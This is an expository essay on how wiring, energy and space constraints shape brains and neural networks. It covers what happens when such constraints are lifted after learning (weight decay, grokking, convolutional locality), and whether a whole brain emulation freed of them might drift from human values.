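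Training on a task also produces some errors typical of people. Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found that many classic features of human face perception, such as being much worse at recognizing upside-down faces, appear in convolutional networks trained to recognize faces. People also see faces in clouds and electrical sockets, and Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, found a human-like version of this in networks trained on both faces and objects. Such errors make a network more human-like without making it better at generalizing.

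More accurate networks behave more like people in some ways but not in others. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, more accurate networks confused objects in more human-like ways. Linsley and colleagues cite studies in which more accurate networks relied less on the parts of an image that people use, and were worse at predicting which images people find similar. Lu and colleagues' smoothness penalty, a spatial constraint, made errors more human-like while slightly lowering accuracy, so higher accuracy cannot explain the change.

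Networks whose activity resembles the brain's sometimes have a related ability. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes networks trained only to predict the responses of separate areas of visual cortex. The network fitted to the face area was better at telling faces apart than networks fitted to other areas or a network trained on a task. Because these networks learned from brain data, they show what information the area contains but not what causes such an area to develop.

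### Limits on time, computation and communication

Most of these tests use networks that have already learned from a million images or more, so they provide little evidence about how people learn from far less. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that human intelligence gets its particular character from three limits that machines can often avoid.

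The first is time. A person who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would not survive, and people have less than a million hours of experience to learn from. The language model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens, or pieces of text, which Griffiths estimates would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud. Designers can usually get more data for a machine, but people are limited to their own lifetimes, so they need inductive biases that point to the right solution. Griffiths suggests that evolution supplies many of these, much as training on a large dataset prepares a network to learn a new task quickly. The advantage of convolutional networks when data are scarce fits this argument.

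The second limit is computation. A person has one brain of fixed capacity and can't add another for a harder problem. Griffiths attributes people's habit of dividing problems into parts and reusing earlier solutions to this limit. A computer can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a booklet and proceed through subgoals, such as completing one side.

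The third constraint is communication. People cannot copy what they know directly from one brain to another, as machines can with data and learned weights, so they rely on language, teaching and institutions to accumulate knowledge over generations.

Of the three, only the limit on computation is close to the physical costs discussed here. Energy and space restrict how many neurons a brain can have, how strongly they can connect and how many can be active. Griffiths takes the brain's capacity as given, doesn't discuss wiring, and mentions energy only in passing, when he notes that people carry their own power supply. The limit on time concerns how much a person can experience in a lifetime, not the delay in an axon, which the brain can shorten by using more space. The limit on communication applies between people, but most of the cortex's energy goes to communication within one brain.

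Griffiths describes the limit on computation with an objective much like the penalized losses in earlier sections. A reasoner chooses which computations to carry out so as to maximize

expected benefit of the resulting action − cost of the computation.

If another hour of planning would improve the outcome by 3 units but carry a penalty of 5, the reasoner should act now. The penalty could come from energy use, a deadline or a charge for processor time. A system might therefore learn to divide problems into parts as people do because its designers limited its computation, even if its units had no penalty for wiring or energy use. Griffiths similarly suggests that space probes, which have to act on their own with limited power and slow communication, might come to share some human characteristics.

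The argument implies that systems without these limits may lack the corresponding human traits, but it doesn't establish that they must. A language model might learn to divide problems into steps from examples in human writing, without having the limit that led people to do so.

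## What remains when a constraint is lifted after learning

Nearly all experiments compare networks trained under a constraint with networks that never had it. A brain emulation would be a different case, because physical constraints would already have shaped the brain it copied. In the closest experiments, researchers train a network under a constraint, then remove the constraint and observe what happens. Usually the constraint is a penalty on squared weights or a restriction to local connections, not a wiring cost.

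### Frozen weights, the same task and a new task

The effect of removing a constraint depends on whether the network keeps learning and what it is trained on. For example, the two-input network described at the start had to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1). With a length penalty of γ = 1, its weights ended at (1.5, 0), so it ignored the distant input.

If the weights now stay fixed, removing the penalty doesn't change the network's answers, because the penalty affected those answers only by changing the weights. If training continues on the same example, gradient descent, the usual training method, corrects the remaining error of 0.5 by raising each weight by 0.25, since both weights affect the error equally. If the correct answer then changes to 3, further training raises each weight by another 0.5.

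| Training | Weights | Share of strength on the distant input |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty, then frozen | 1.5, 0 | 0% |
| Penalty lifted, same task | 1.75, 0.25 | 12.5% |
| Penalty lifted, then new task | 2.25, 0.75 | 25% |
| Never any penalty, same task | 1, 1 | 50% |
| Never any penalty, then new task | 1.5, 1.5 | 50% |

The last two rows assume that both weights start at zero. The old preference for the nearby input remains because nothing in the data removes it, but new learning no longer favors that input. With the penalty still on, the new task would have changed only the nearby connection, giving (2.5, 0).

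Freezing the weights preserves a network's behaviour after a constraint is lifted only if the constraint acted solely through the weights. In the networks of Mészáros and colleagues, distance also determines how long a signal takes to arrive. Removing the distances would change the timing, and therefore the network's outputs, even if the weights stayed the same.

### Dropping a penalty partway through training

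Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, tested continued learning on the same task. They trained networks for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, to sort small photographs into ten categories. They applied *weight decay*, a penalty on squared weights, for only part of the training.

| Weight decay | Errors on new images |
|---|---|
| Throughout | about 5% |
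| First 100 epochs only | about 5% |
| From epoch 50 to the end | about 7% |

Networks that dropped the penalty after 100 epochs did as well as those that kept it, and in one architecture dropping it at epoch 75 improved accuracy. Networks that started it at epoch 50 and kept it at full strength until the end of training did worse. In another test, 50 epochs of weight decay raised accuracy, compared with no weight decay, by 1.92 percentage points if they began at the start of training, 1.39 points if they began at epoch 25, and 0.24 points if they began at epoch 50.

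The networks' weights kept changing after the weight decay penalty ended. Networks that lost the penalty at epoch 25 or 50 ended up in different regions of the space of possible weights, while those that lost it at epoch 75 or later all ended up in a similar region. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that weight decay steers early training towards a region that contains many good solutions, after which it matters little which one the network reaches. They compare this with critical periods in animals, when a temporary deficit can have permanent effects.

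Their training schedule may make the result look more durable than it is. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, fell by 3% every epoch, so the rates after epoch 100 add up to less than 5% of the total over training. The same pattern appeared when the rate dropped tenfold every 60 epochs, but a test with a constant rate was inconclusive because those networks made almost twice as many errors. A network whose learning rate stayed high might drift further. The comparison also covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the networks' internal organization survived.

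### Releasing a network from local connections

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, did measure the organization. They began with a convolutional network, whose units connect only to small patches. At various points in training, they converted it into a fully connected network that gave exactly the same answers. The conversion added all the missing connections with a strength of zero and let training change them. If a unit covers 3 × 3 pixels of a 32 × 32 image, for example, it uses 9 of 1,024 possible connections for each colour, and the conversion makes the other 1,015 available.

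The released networks then trained for 100 more epochs without weight decay, so no penalty held the old structure in place.

| Network | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Fully connected from the start | 55–57.5% |
| Released before any training | about 62.5% |
| Released after about 20 epochs | above 72% |
| Convolutional throughout | about 72% |

Accuracy rose after the constraint was lifted, regardless of when that happened. Even an untrained convolutional layout gave the network a better starting point than random connections did, and 20 epochs under the constraint were enough for it to match a network that stayed constrained throughout.

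d'Ascoli and colleagues measured how much of the local structure survived. Weights outside the original patches always made up less than 1% of the sum of squared weights in the released networks, compared with about 94% in the ordinary fully connected network. Networks released earlier moved further from their convolutional layout. Accuracy stayed high close to that layout and fell to the ordinary network's level further away.

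The new connections were useless on their own but improved accuracy when combined with the old ones. So the released networks kept what they had learned under the constraint and added to it, as the two-input network did. After the release, they also trained with a learning rate ten times smaller, which limited how much their weights could change.

A constraint can also act only through the starting weights. d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, worked with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. Each patch gathers information from the others through *attention*, a set of weights that normally depends on the patches' content. In the first ten of twelve layers, they mixed this with attention that depends on position:

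attention = (1 − g) × content attention + g × position attention.

The position part initially imitates a convolution, so each patch attends mostly to its neighbours. The gate g starts at about 0.73. Training can change both the gate and the range of the position part, with no penalty for becoming less local.

During 300 epochs of training on ImageNet, attention spread over longer distances in all ten layers. In layers 6 to 10 the average gate fell to zero, so those layers made almost no use of position. Some parts of layers 1 to 5 kept using it, and the network still ended up more local overall than an ordinary transformer. The recurrent networks with the geometry of a real brain also acquired their spatial structure early and later lost part of it, even though their penalty stayed on.

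The local start seemed to help most when data were scarce:

| Share of training images used | Ordinary transformer | ConViT |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% |

Most of this advantage, however, comes from other parts of the design. D'Ascoli and colleagues removed the features one at a time from a slightly larger version. With 10% of the images, the local starting weights accounted for 2.8 points of the total 11.9-point advantage, and the gates and the new type of layer accounted for the rest.

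The starting weights also can't explain all of the surviving locality, because ordinary transformers became more local on their own in the first few epochs, and their lower layers stayed that way. A structure that helps with the task will survive after its original constraint is lifted, and it may have arisen without that constraint.

### A general rule after weight decay stops

In *grokking*, a network first fits its training data while failing on new cases, and much later starts to get the new cases right. Experiments on grokking follow the network as it keeps training after finding a general rule. A standard task is addition on a clock with 113 hours. The network trains on some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and has to answer the rest.

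*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the late improvement to weight decay. A network can memorize the answers or learn the rule. Memorizing is quicker, but it needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the rule does not.

Suppose the rule has a penalty of 30 and memorizing has a penalty of 0.02 per example. With 1,000 examples, memorizing has the lower penalty, at 20. With 3,000, its penalty is 60, and training under weight decay gradually replaces memorizing with the rule. The two penalties are equal at 1,500 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

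Leaving out weight decay from the start can prevent the rule from forming. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes a typical run without it in which the network never generalized. Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it takes longer and is harder to produce. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this as a gap in their explanation.

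Removing weight decay after the network has learned the rule has a much smaller effect. The most direct test is in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), which took a network that had already learned a task based on correctly nested brackets and continued training it with four settings of weight decay. With no weight decay, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

The network's internal code did change when weight decay was removed. The R² of a linear readout of bracket nesting depth rose from 0.85 to 0.99. Weight decay had compressed this information into a form that a linear readout could only partly recover, and removing the penalty reversed the compression. A network can therefore keep its behaviour while losing a feature of its code that the penalty had produced.

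A network may settle on a solution before its behaviour shows it. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) briefly raised or lowered weight decay after a network had fitted its training data but before it generalized, then restored the original setting and compared the outcome with that of an undisturbed copy. They did this almost 240,000 times, starting from 70 training runs on three tasks.

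In one example run, the network fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% accuracy on new cases around epoch 9,600. Until about epoch 5,000, a brief change in weight decay affected the time of generalization unpredictably and could lead the network to a different solution. After that, a brief increase brought generalization forward and a brief decrease delayed it, but these changes had little effect on which solution the network reached.

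To compare solutions, Lin and Wang moved in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and checked whether errors rose along the way. Errors often rose sharply when weight decay had been changed early in training, but barely rose when it had been changed late. Accuracy on new cases was still at chance when this shift occurred. Because weight decay always returned to its original value, the experiment shows when a network settles on a solution but not whether the solution would last without the penalty.

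### Very long training without a penalty

The removal tests cover limited periods of further training. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained networks for much longer and never used weight decay. One network learned to recognize handwritten digits from a small set of examples. It fitted these within about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy on new digits peaked at around a million steps. By ten million steps that accuracy had fallen to about 50%, although it still classified every training example correctly. A transformer trained on clock addition also lost its ability to generalize.

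*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) reports that weight decay reduced the decline in the digit network but did not prevent it entirely, and that a larger network based on GPT-2 showed the same rise and fall. No penalty was removed from these networks during training, so they don't test removal directly, but they do show that a general solution can deteriorate with further training on the same data, even after a long period of good performance.

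Prakash and Martin also argue that they can detect the decline from the weights alone, with a software tool Martin developed. That claim needs independent testing, but the fall in accuracy does not depend on it.

Transformers can similarly lose *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and Moskovitz (2023) trained transformers on data that they could predict either this way or by storing the answers in their weights. In-context learning appeared first and then gave way to stored answers, while the training loss kept falling. A penalty on squared weights seemed to help in-context learning last.

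By contrast, *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) analyses a simplified model in which in-context learning lasts without a penalty and can fade with one. The outcome depends on how well the network has memorized its data and which parts of the network the penalty acts on. Removing a penalty could therefore preserve or weaken an ability, and knowing only the penalty's name isn't enough to predict which.

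### Learning new tasks

New experience can undo a general solution even while the constraint stays in place. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the clock sums until they answered perfectly, then continued training them on only a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell sharply to near zero. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the results, as they had predicted.

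Their explanation is that memorizing a small subset requires smaller weights than the rule does, so weight decay, which had helped the network find the rule, now helps to destroy it by favouring memorizing. In the illustration above, continuing with only 500 examples would cut the penalty for memorizing to 10, well below the rule's 30. By this reasoning, switching off weight decay before the data narrowed might protect the rule, but Varma and colleagues did not test this, as they changed only the data and the penalty's strength. An ability that a constraint helped produce may depend as much on the range of later experience as on the constraint.

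Evolution may be another case, with changing goals in place of a penalty. Simulated logic circuits and RNA structures can become modular if their goals change over time but always share the same subproblems. Modules are useful here because each change of goal requires only a few new connections. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple mathematical model of this process and of why it speeds up evolution.

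If the goals stop changing, this advantage disappears, and random mutations would probably erode the modules. How quickly they do so probably depends on the kind of mutation. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* that mutations that add random numbers to interaction strengths produce neither sparse nor modular systems, except in special situations. Such mutations would do little to preserve existing modules.

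Gradient descent differs from evolution here because it changes weights mainly to reduce errors. If a network already fits its data when the constraint is lifted, its structure tends to change slowly, as in the convolutional networks. New tasks produce new errors, and training then changes whichever connections reduce them, whether short or long. Structure from earlier learning should last longest where it helps with the new tasks or where learning them doesn't require changing it.

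For wiring costs, this remains a prediction. Clune and colleagues kept the connection cost in place when they changed the task of their evolved networks, so the experiment tested how quickly the networks adapted, not whether their modules would survive without the cost. Published tests that lift a wiring penalty after learning are hard to find, even among studies of spatial networks from 2025 and 2026. Mészáros and colleagues and Shakiba and colleagues compared networks that had different penalties or starting weights from the beginning.

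In a vision network, modules may be less durable than local connections. Neighbouring pixels usually belong together, so the task helps to maintain local connections. Modular wiring that Adorante and colleagues built into networks without a wiring penalty did not consistently improve accuracy. Where modules don't improve accuracy, only the wiring penalty favours them, and once it is removed, further training would not restore modules that new learning had blurred.

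## Which costs a brain emulation would stop paying

The worry about emulating a brain without its physical limits rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The costs of wiring, space and energy shaped the structure of the human brain.
2. That structure helps people to generalize in a human way.
3. Human values depend on how people generalize.
4. An emulation that stopped paying these costs would gradually lose the structure.

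If all four premises are true, an emulation could begin with a person's values and drift away from them as it learned, even if nobody meant to change it. Only the last premise concerns emulation itself, and it could fail in two ways. An emulation might still be subject to the constraints in some form, or the structure might survive without them. The experiments on lifting constraints suggest that structure often survives for a while, and probably longest where it helps with new tasks. Whether an emulation would escape the constraints depends on what it copies from the brain and on what people change afterwards.

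### What an emulation copies

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) laid out a roadmap for the technology in *Whole Brain Emulation*. In the procedure they consider simplest, researchers slice a preserved brain, image the slices, trace the cells and synapses, and store the result in a database. A program then applies *update rules*, which determine how each part of the brain changes from moment to moment in response to the parts it interacts with. If the database and the rules were accurate, nobody would need to know why a piece of cortex is arranged as it is.

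The database would contain the modules, maps and long connections of the adult brain, and running the copy on a computer would not remove them. But an emulation could not keep this structure frozen. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that without synaptic change it would be severely confused and unable to form new long-term memories. It would also have to start learning at once, because its body would be unfamiliar. If the scan left out the spinal cord, the emulated brain might need months of subjective time to adapt to a generic one, during which its simulated body would be practically paralysed.

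A faithful emulation needs the rules by which synapses change, and some of these rules themselves limit activity or synaptic strength. Many synapses weaken temporarily after repeated use. In the BCM rule, one of the learning models Sandberg and Bostrom list, a synapse strengthens only if the receiving neuron's activity exceeds a threshold, which rises when the neuron has recently been very active.

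The learning rule that Inoue and colleagues studied shows how such a limit works. The strength of the synapse from input i to output j changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = η zⱼ (xᵢ − Σₖ zₖ wᵢₖ),

where xᵢ is the input's activity, zⱼ is the output's activity, between 0 and 1, and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose the input has an activity of 1 and connects to three outputs with activities of 1, 0.5 and 0. If the synapses to the two active outputs have strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so both synapses grow. At strengths of 0.9 and 0.6 the sum is 1.2, and both shrink. An input's synapses therefore compete for a limited total strength.

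Inoue and colleagues ran this rule on networks that classified video clips from sound and images. For the same amount of task-relevant information, these networks mostly retained less irrelevant information about the input than conventionally trained sparse networks, but they were slightly less accurate on some datasets. Because the limit is part of the rule, an emulation that copied such a rule would keep the limit on any hardware, even without the energy shortage that may once have favoured it.

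Supply also limits neurons. A neuron that fires too much may run short of fuel, and an emulation reproduces this shortage only if its model includes fuel. Most workshop participants expected a successful emulation to need one of three levels of detail.

| Level of detail | What the model contains | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Connections, firing and the states of synapses | 8,000 |
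| Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages | 10,000 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of transmitters and of metabolites, such as fuel molecules | 1,000,000 |

The spiking network takes the least memory of the three, and it does not model a limited fuel supply. Sandberg and Bostrom are unsure whether an emulation would need to include other parts of the energy supply. They rate it "somewhat likely" that an emulation would have to model the body's chemistry, but only "possible" that it would have to model glial cells, which may help regulate the local supply of energy and oxygen. A model without these parts might behave correctly for days but learn differently from a brain over years.

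### Whether wiring is enough

A wiring diagram alone would not determine how an emulation behaves. Suppose a neuron receives a constant input of 1 and also excites itself through a connection of strength 0.8. If its *gain*, or how strongly it responds to its total input, is g, its activity x settles where

x = g(0.8x + 1), which gives x = g/(1 − 0.8g).

With the same wiring, the activity settles at 5 when the gain is 1 and at about 0.83 when the gain is 0.5. When the gain is 1.25, it grows without limit.

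In real neurons, the gain depends partly on ion channels and on neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Electron microscopy reveals little about either. Sandberg and Bostrom say it is unclear how much a synapse's shape reveals about its strength, and they call estimating such quantities from images the hardest and least understood step in interpreting a scan. Researchers had mapped the connections of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* by 1986, but more than twenty years later they still lacked detailed measurements of the neurons' electrical behaviour.

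According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), models of the worm that combine its wiring with a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain reproduce the known dynamics of some circuits. These results suggest that wiring narrows down a network's activity considerably, at least in small brains. However, these models do not reproduce everything a particular animal does.

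Better microscopes and automated tracing have also made mapping cheaper since the original worm map, which the report estimates cost about $16,500 per neuron, or roughly $5 million for the whole animal. At that price, mapping a human brain of 100 billion neurons would cost more than $1,600 trillion. Methods for recording neural activity have improved too, but none can yet capture every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

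Missing measurements could introduce the problem of inductive bias before anyone modifies the emulation. If neither the scan nor the recordings determine the gains and synaptic strengths, researchers have to estimate them, and newer simulation software lets them do so by adjusting a model until it fits the data. Many settings may fit equally well, so a fitting procedure with no penalty on activity could arrive at one that matches the recordings but divides information among the neurons differently from the original brain, as the rotated code did with two variables.

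### Costs on a computer

A computer also uses energy, space and time, but for different things. One common way to simulate neurons is to update all of them at short, regular intervals. Per second of brain time, the computation is then

cᵤN/dt + cₚFNp,

where N is the number of neurons, dt the interval, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. The constants cᵤ and cₚ are the computation needed for one update of a neuron and for one spike to reach one synapse. With an interval of 0.1 milliseconds, each neuron needs 10,000 updates per second, even if it never fires. Firing once per second through 10,000 synapses adds 10,000 deliveries, each of which takes less computation than an update. A silent neuron therefore still needs more than half as much computation as one that fires once per second.

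Another method computes only when a spike arrives, so its computation grows in proportion to firing, much as signalling energy does in a brain. Both methods can simulate the same neurons, but sparse activity reduces computation only in this one.

An emulated synapse mainly uses memory. The roadmap allows eight bytes per synapse in the spiking network, regardless of the synapse's strength or the distance between the neurons it connects. Inoue and colleagues point out that ordinary processors usually compute a connection even when it contributes nothing. Distance matters again when the emulated neurons are spread over many processors, because sending signals between processors is slow. Programmers reduce this traffic by keeping strongly connected parts together. The delay is a kind of wiring cost, but it affects where neurons are placed in the machine, not which neurons connect.

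A shortage of energy or space in a brain affects the cells and synapses themselves. In an emulation, extra firing would raise the electricity bill or slow the simulation, but the emulated synapses would not change as a result unless someone had programmed them to.

Brain cells are noisy whether or not the noise is useful, but an emulation has to generate its noise. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a random number generator to be good enough. Someone could leave the noise out to save computing time or make the emulation more reliable. In the networks of Qian and colleagues, noise that grew with activity produced modules, so leaving it out of an emulation might remove one of the pressures that keep functions separate.

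### Running faster

Speeding up an emulation would change nothing inside it if every process sped up equally. Neurons would fire and synapses would change in the same order, only sooner by an outside clock.

Communication delay would still limit how far apart an emulation's processors could be. A signal takes about one millisecond to cross the brain along the fastest axons, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore conclude that the processors of a real-time emulation can be no further apart than that without adding delay. At 1,000 times normal speed, the limit would be 300 metres.

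Extra delay could change what the emulation learns. At many synapses, an input that arrives just before the neuron fires strengthens the connection, and one that arrives just after weakens it. A timing difference of less than five milliseconds can determine which happens. If an input normally arrives three milliseconds before the neuron fires, an extra delay of four milliseconds makes it arrive one millisecond after, so the synapse weakens instead of strengthening.

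An emulation running 100 times faster than normal would also need a simulated environment at its own speed. The outside world would seem almost motionless to it, and people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental deficits within days. At ten times normal speed, an emulation would go through a decade of learning every year, so any gradual loss of structure would take a tenth of the calendar time.

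Running a brain emulation faster would ease the shortage of lifetime experience, which Griffiths counts among the limits on human intelligence. Speed alone would leave the wiring and learning rules in place, so it is the least worrying of the likely changes.

### Lifting limits on activity and synapses

Inhibition and other mechanisms that restrain firing save energy, but they also keep a network stable, so an operator who relaxed or removed them would probably notice the effect quickly. In the example of the neuron that excites itself, increasing the gain from 1 to 1.2 raises the activity from 5 to 30.

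Removing a fuel shortage but leaving these mechanisms in place would be harder to detect. The emulation might behave as before, because its wiring already keeps most neurons quiet. Over time, new learning could produce codes that use more energy. Without a penalty on activity, the separate and rotated codes described earlier are equally good, and either could support the same behaviour at first. The mixing in rotated codes would matter more if later learning required changing one variable without disturbing another.

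In the cortex, lack of space may force a new synapse to replace an old one. An emulation would not have this limit, so it could keep both and perhaps forget less. But if Inoue and colleagues' rule lost the sum that makes synapses compete, the change in each synapse would be η zⱼ xᵢ, which is never negative for positive inputs, so synapses would never shrink. Letting connections accumulate would also remove one source of modularity, since sparse networks tend to be modular whatever they compute.

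### Adding neurons or long connections

An operator might enlarge an emulation to give it a better memory or new abilities. But adult brains grow new neurons in only a few regions, and very few appear in the neocortex, the outer layer that makes up most of the human brain. Copying the adult brain's update rules would therefore provide no tested rule for connecting new cortical neurons to old ones.

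Adding long connections would directly weaken the division into modules. The network used earlier to illustrate modularity had 80% of its connections within one half or the other, and a Q of 0.3. If it has 100 connections, adding 40 between the halves would leave 80 of 140 within a half and lower Q to about 0.07.

That calculation treats all connections as equally strong. If the new ones start at zero strength, the emulation's behaviour stays the same until learning strengthens them. When d'Ascoli and colleagues lifted their networks' restriction to local connections, the added weights stayed small and improved accuracy. But those networks continued training on the same task, with small changes to the weights, whereas an enlarged emulation would face new tasks over many years. Whether its old divisions survived would depend on whether its learning rules still favoured short connections or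 on how useful the divisions were.

### Training for a new purpose

Training an emulation to perform better at a task poses the greatest risk. Synapses in a brain change according to nearby signals, such as the activity of the two neurons and the local concentration of neuromodulators. The usual training method for artificial networks instead calculates how each weight affects an error and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Using this method on an emulation would replace the learning rules copied from the brain, along with any limits they contain.

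Sandberg and Bostrom expect that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact, and an employer might prefer a copy trained to do one job better over a faithful one. A faithful emulation would then serve as starting weights, which training could keep or overwrite.

Training could also replace the lost constraint with a wiring penalty. The database would hold the positions of neurons and the paths of their axons, so researchers could calculate the length of every connection and add the penalty to the objective. Wiring would then constrain the emulation again, though only in the form its trainers chose. The experiments with different penalties showed that penalizing connection strength produces different modules from penalizing both strength and distance.

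### Why evolution kept the limits

Some of these changes might be improvements. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, propose a test for changes to the human body and brain. If a change would be an improvement, they ask, why have people not already evolved that way? They describe three kinds of answer that leave room for improvement:

- Conditions have changed. A strong appetite for sugar and fat helped people survive when food was scarce, and now contributes to obesity.
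- Evolution favours reproduction, while people value other things. Contraception is useful to them for a reason that natural selection would never reward.
- Evolution cannot reach some solutions. It cannot make silicon chips, and it may be unable to remove the appendix step by step, because a smaller appendix is more prone to infection.

An updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), compares the test to G. K. Chesterton's principle that nobody should remove a fence before finding out why it is there.

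Bostrom and Sandberg apply the test to mental energy. Effortful thinking uses extra fuel, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce. Most people in rich countries now have more than enough food, so a treatment that increased both their mental energy and the calories they burn would pass. Reducing sleep passes less easily, because sleep has poorly understood functions besides saving energy.

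The case for lifting the brain's energy limits looks even stronger for an emulation, which does not need food. The case for running it faster would also hold, because evolution had no way to build axons that carry signals at the speed of light.

But the test can miss a constraint that also acts as an inductive bias. Suppose evolution limited the brain's activity only because food was scarce. The limit could still have pushed brains towards codes that help them generalize, as a side effect that natural selection never had to favour. Asking why evolution kept the limit would then reveal the food shortage but not the side effect. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that evolution may have more than one sufficient reason for avoiding a change, but a useful side effect need not be one of those reasons.

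Exercise is a parallel case. For most of human history, people had to exert themselves physically to get food. Machines removed much of that effort, and people became ill because their bodies depended on it. Gyms replace it artificially, much as a wiring penalty could replace the physical constraint that axons impose on a brain.

The verdict also depends on what counts as an improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg define an enhancement as any change that improves a function beyond its normal healthy state, and note that an enhancement need not be desirable. If an emulation is meant to preserve a particular person, better performance can be a failure when it comes from generalizing differently from that person.

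If the energy limit only saves fuel, lifting it is safe, but if it also guides learning, lifting it could change the person. Both accounts are plausible on present evidence. When plausible accounts conflict, Bostrom and Sandberg recommend weighing the probabilities, gathering more information or giving up the change.

Emulation would make this information unusually easy to gather. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an invertebrate before scanning it, to check whether the emulation retains what the animal learned. They also note that recorded sensory signals can be replayed to different variants of the same emulation. Researchers could therefore emulate one insect with and without its energy limits, give both copies the same new experiences, and compare how they respond to situations neither has met.

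## Whether human values depend on this structure

The worry about emulation also rests on the premise that human values depend on how people generalize. Nobody learns a separate value for every situation. Most children first learn about fairness among family and friends, and later decide what they owe a stranger. How far they extend the lesson depends on how similar the new case seems to the old ones.

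Suppose someone has learned from two experiences that it is good to share fairly with a friend. Each experience has a score of 40 on a scale where 0 is neutral, and the two have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, where 1 would mean identical. Gaussian process regression, a standard way to predict a new case from similar ones, then gives sharing fairly with a stranger a score of

c × (40 + 40)/(1 + 0.6) = 50c,

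where c is the similarity between the new case and each of the old ones. For a person with c = 0.8 the score is 40, so fairness matters as much with strangers as with friends. For a person with c = 0.2 it is 10. These two people had the same lessons and agree about friends, but they treat strangers differently.

### Learning values from human-like similarities

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether programs learn human values better when their measures of similarity are closer to people's. They wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. One group of 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, fairness and loyalty.

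The programs predicted an action's rating from the ratings of similar actions. Each program used a fixed set of similarities from one of 20 language models, and the correlation between these similarities and people's ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Each program learned over 1,000 turns. On each turn, it chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 25 and received people's average rating of that action. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

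The table shows the correlation between how human-like a program's similarities were and how highly people rated the actions it chose. The last column includes only the similarities between an old action and a new one.

| Quality | While learning | New actions | New actions, old–new similarities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
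| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.06 |

More human-like similarities helped most with new actions. The similarities between old and new actions mattered most because the formula's predictions are more sensitive to them. When c = 0.5, the predicted score for sharing with a stranger is 25. An error of 0.2 in c changes that score by 10 points, while lowering the similarity between the two old cases by 0.2 changes it by less than 4. Difficulty was the exception, perhaps because what counts as difficult depends on a person's own abilities.

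These results are correlations across 20 models, but Wynn and colleagues also changed the similarities directly. Performance improved for every language model when they gradually blended its similarities with people's. They also ran a control experiment with similarities based on the length of each description. When choosing among the new actions, a program that used people's similarities made 18 choices rated below 50 for morality, while the length-based program made 438.

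The evidence that human-like learners need fewer examples is weaker. It comes from simulations in which programs with more accurate similarities found the best actions in fewer turns. Wynn and colleagues calculated the accurate similarities from the same scores the programs had to learn, so faster learning was almost guaranteed. In the experiment with human ratings, every program had the same 1,000 turns.

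People's similarity ratings may also partly measure the values that the programs were meant to learn. Someone who rates stealing a quarter as similar to refusing to pay a taxi driver may do so because both are wrong.

The programs were also very different from brains, because their similarities stayed fixed, whereas a brain's representations change as it learns. The ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the actions came from a single collection about justice. Most importantly, no program had a wiring or energy cost. The experiment supports the idea that what seems alike to a learner affects which values it extends to new cases, but it doesn't show that physical costs affect what seems alike.

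### How a physical cost could change what seems alike

Some effects of physical constraints would not change how similar cases are to each other. The distances between cases are the same in the separate and rotated codes described earlier, so a learner that relies only on distances would extend its values to new cases in the same way with either code.

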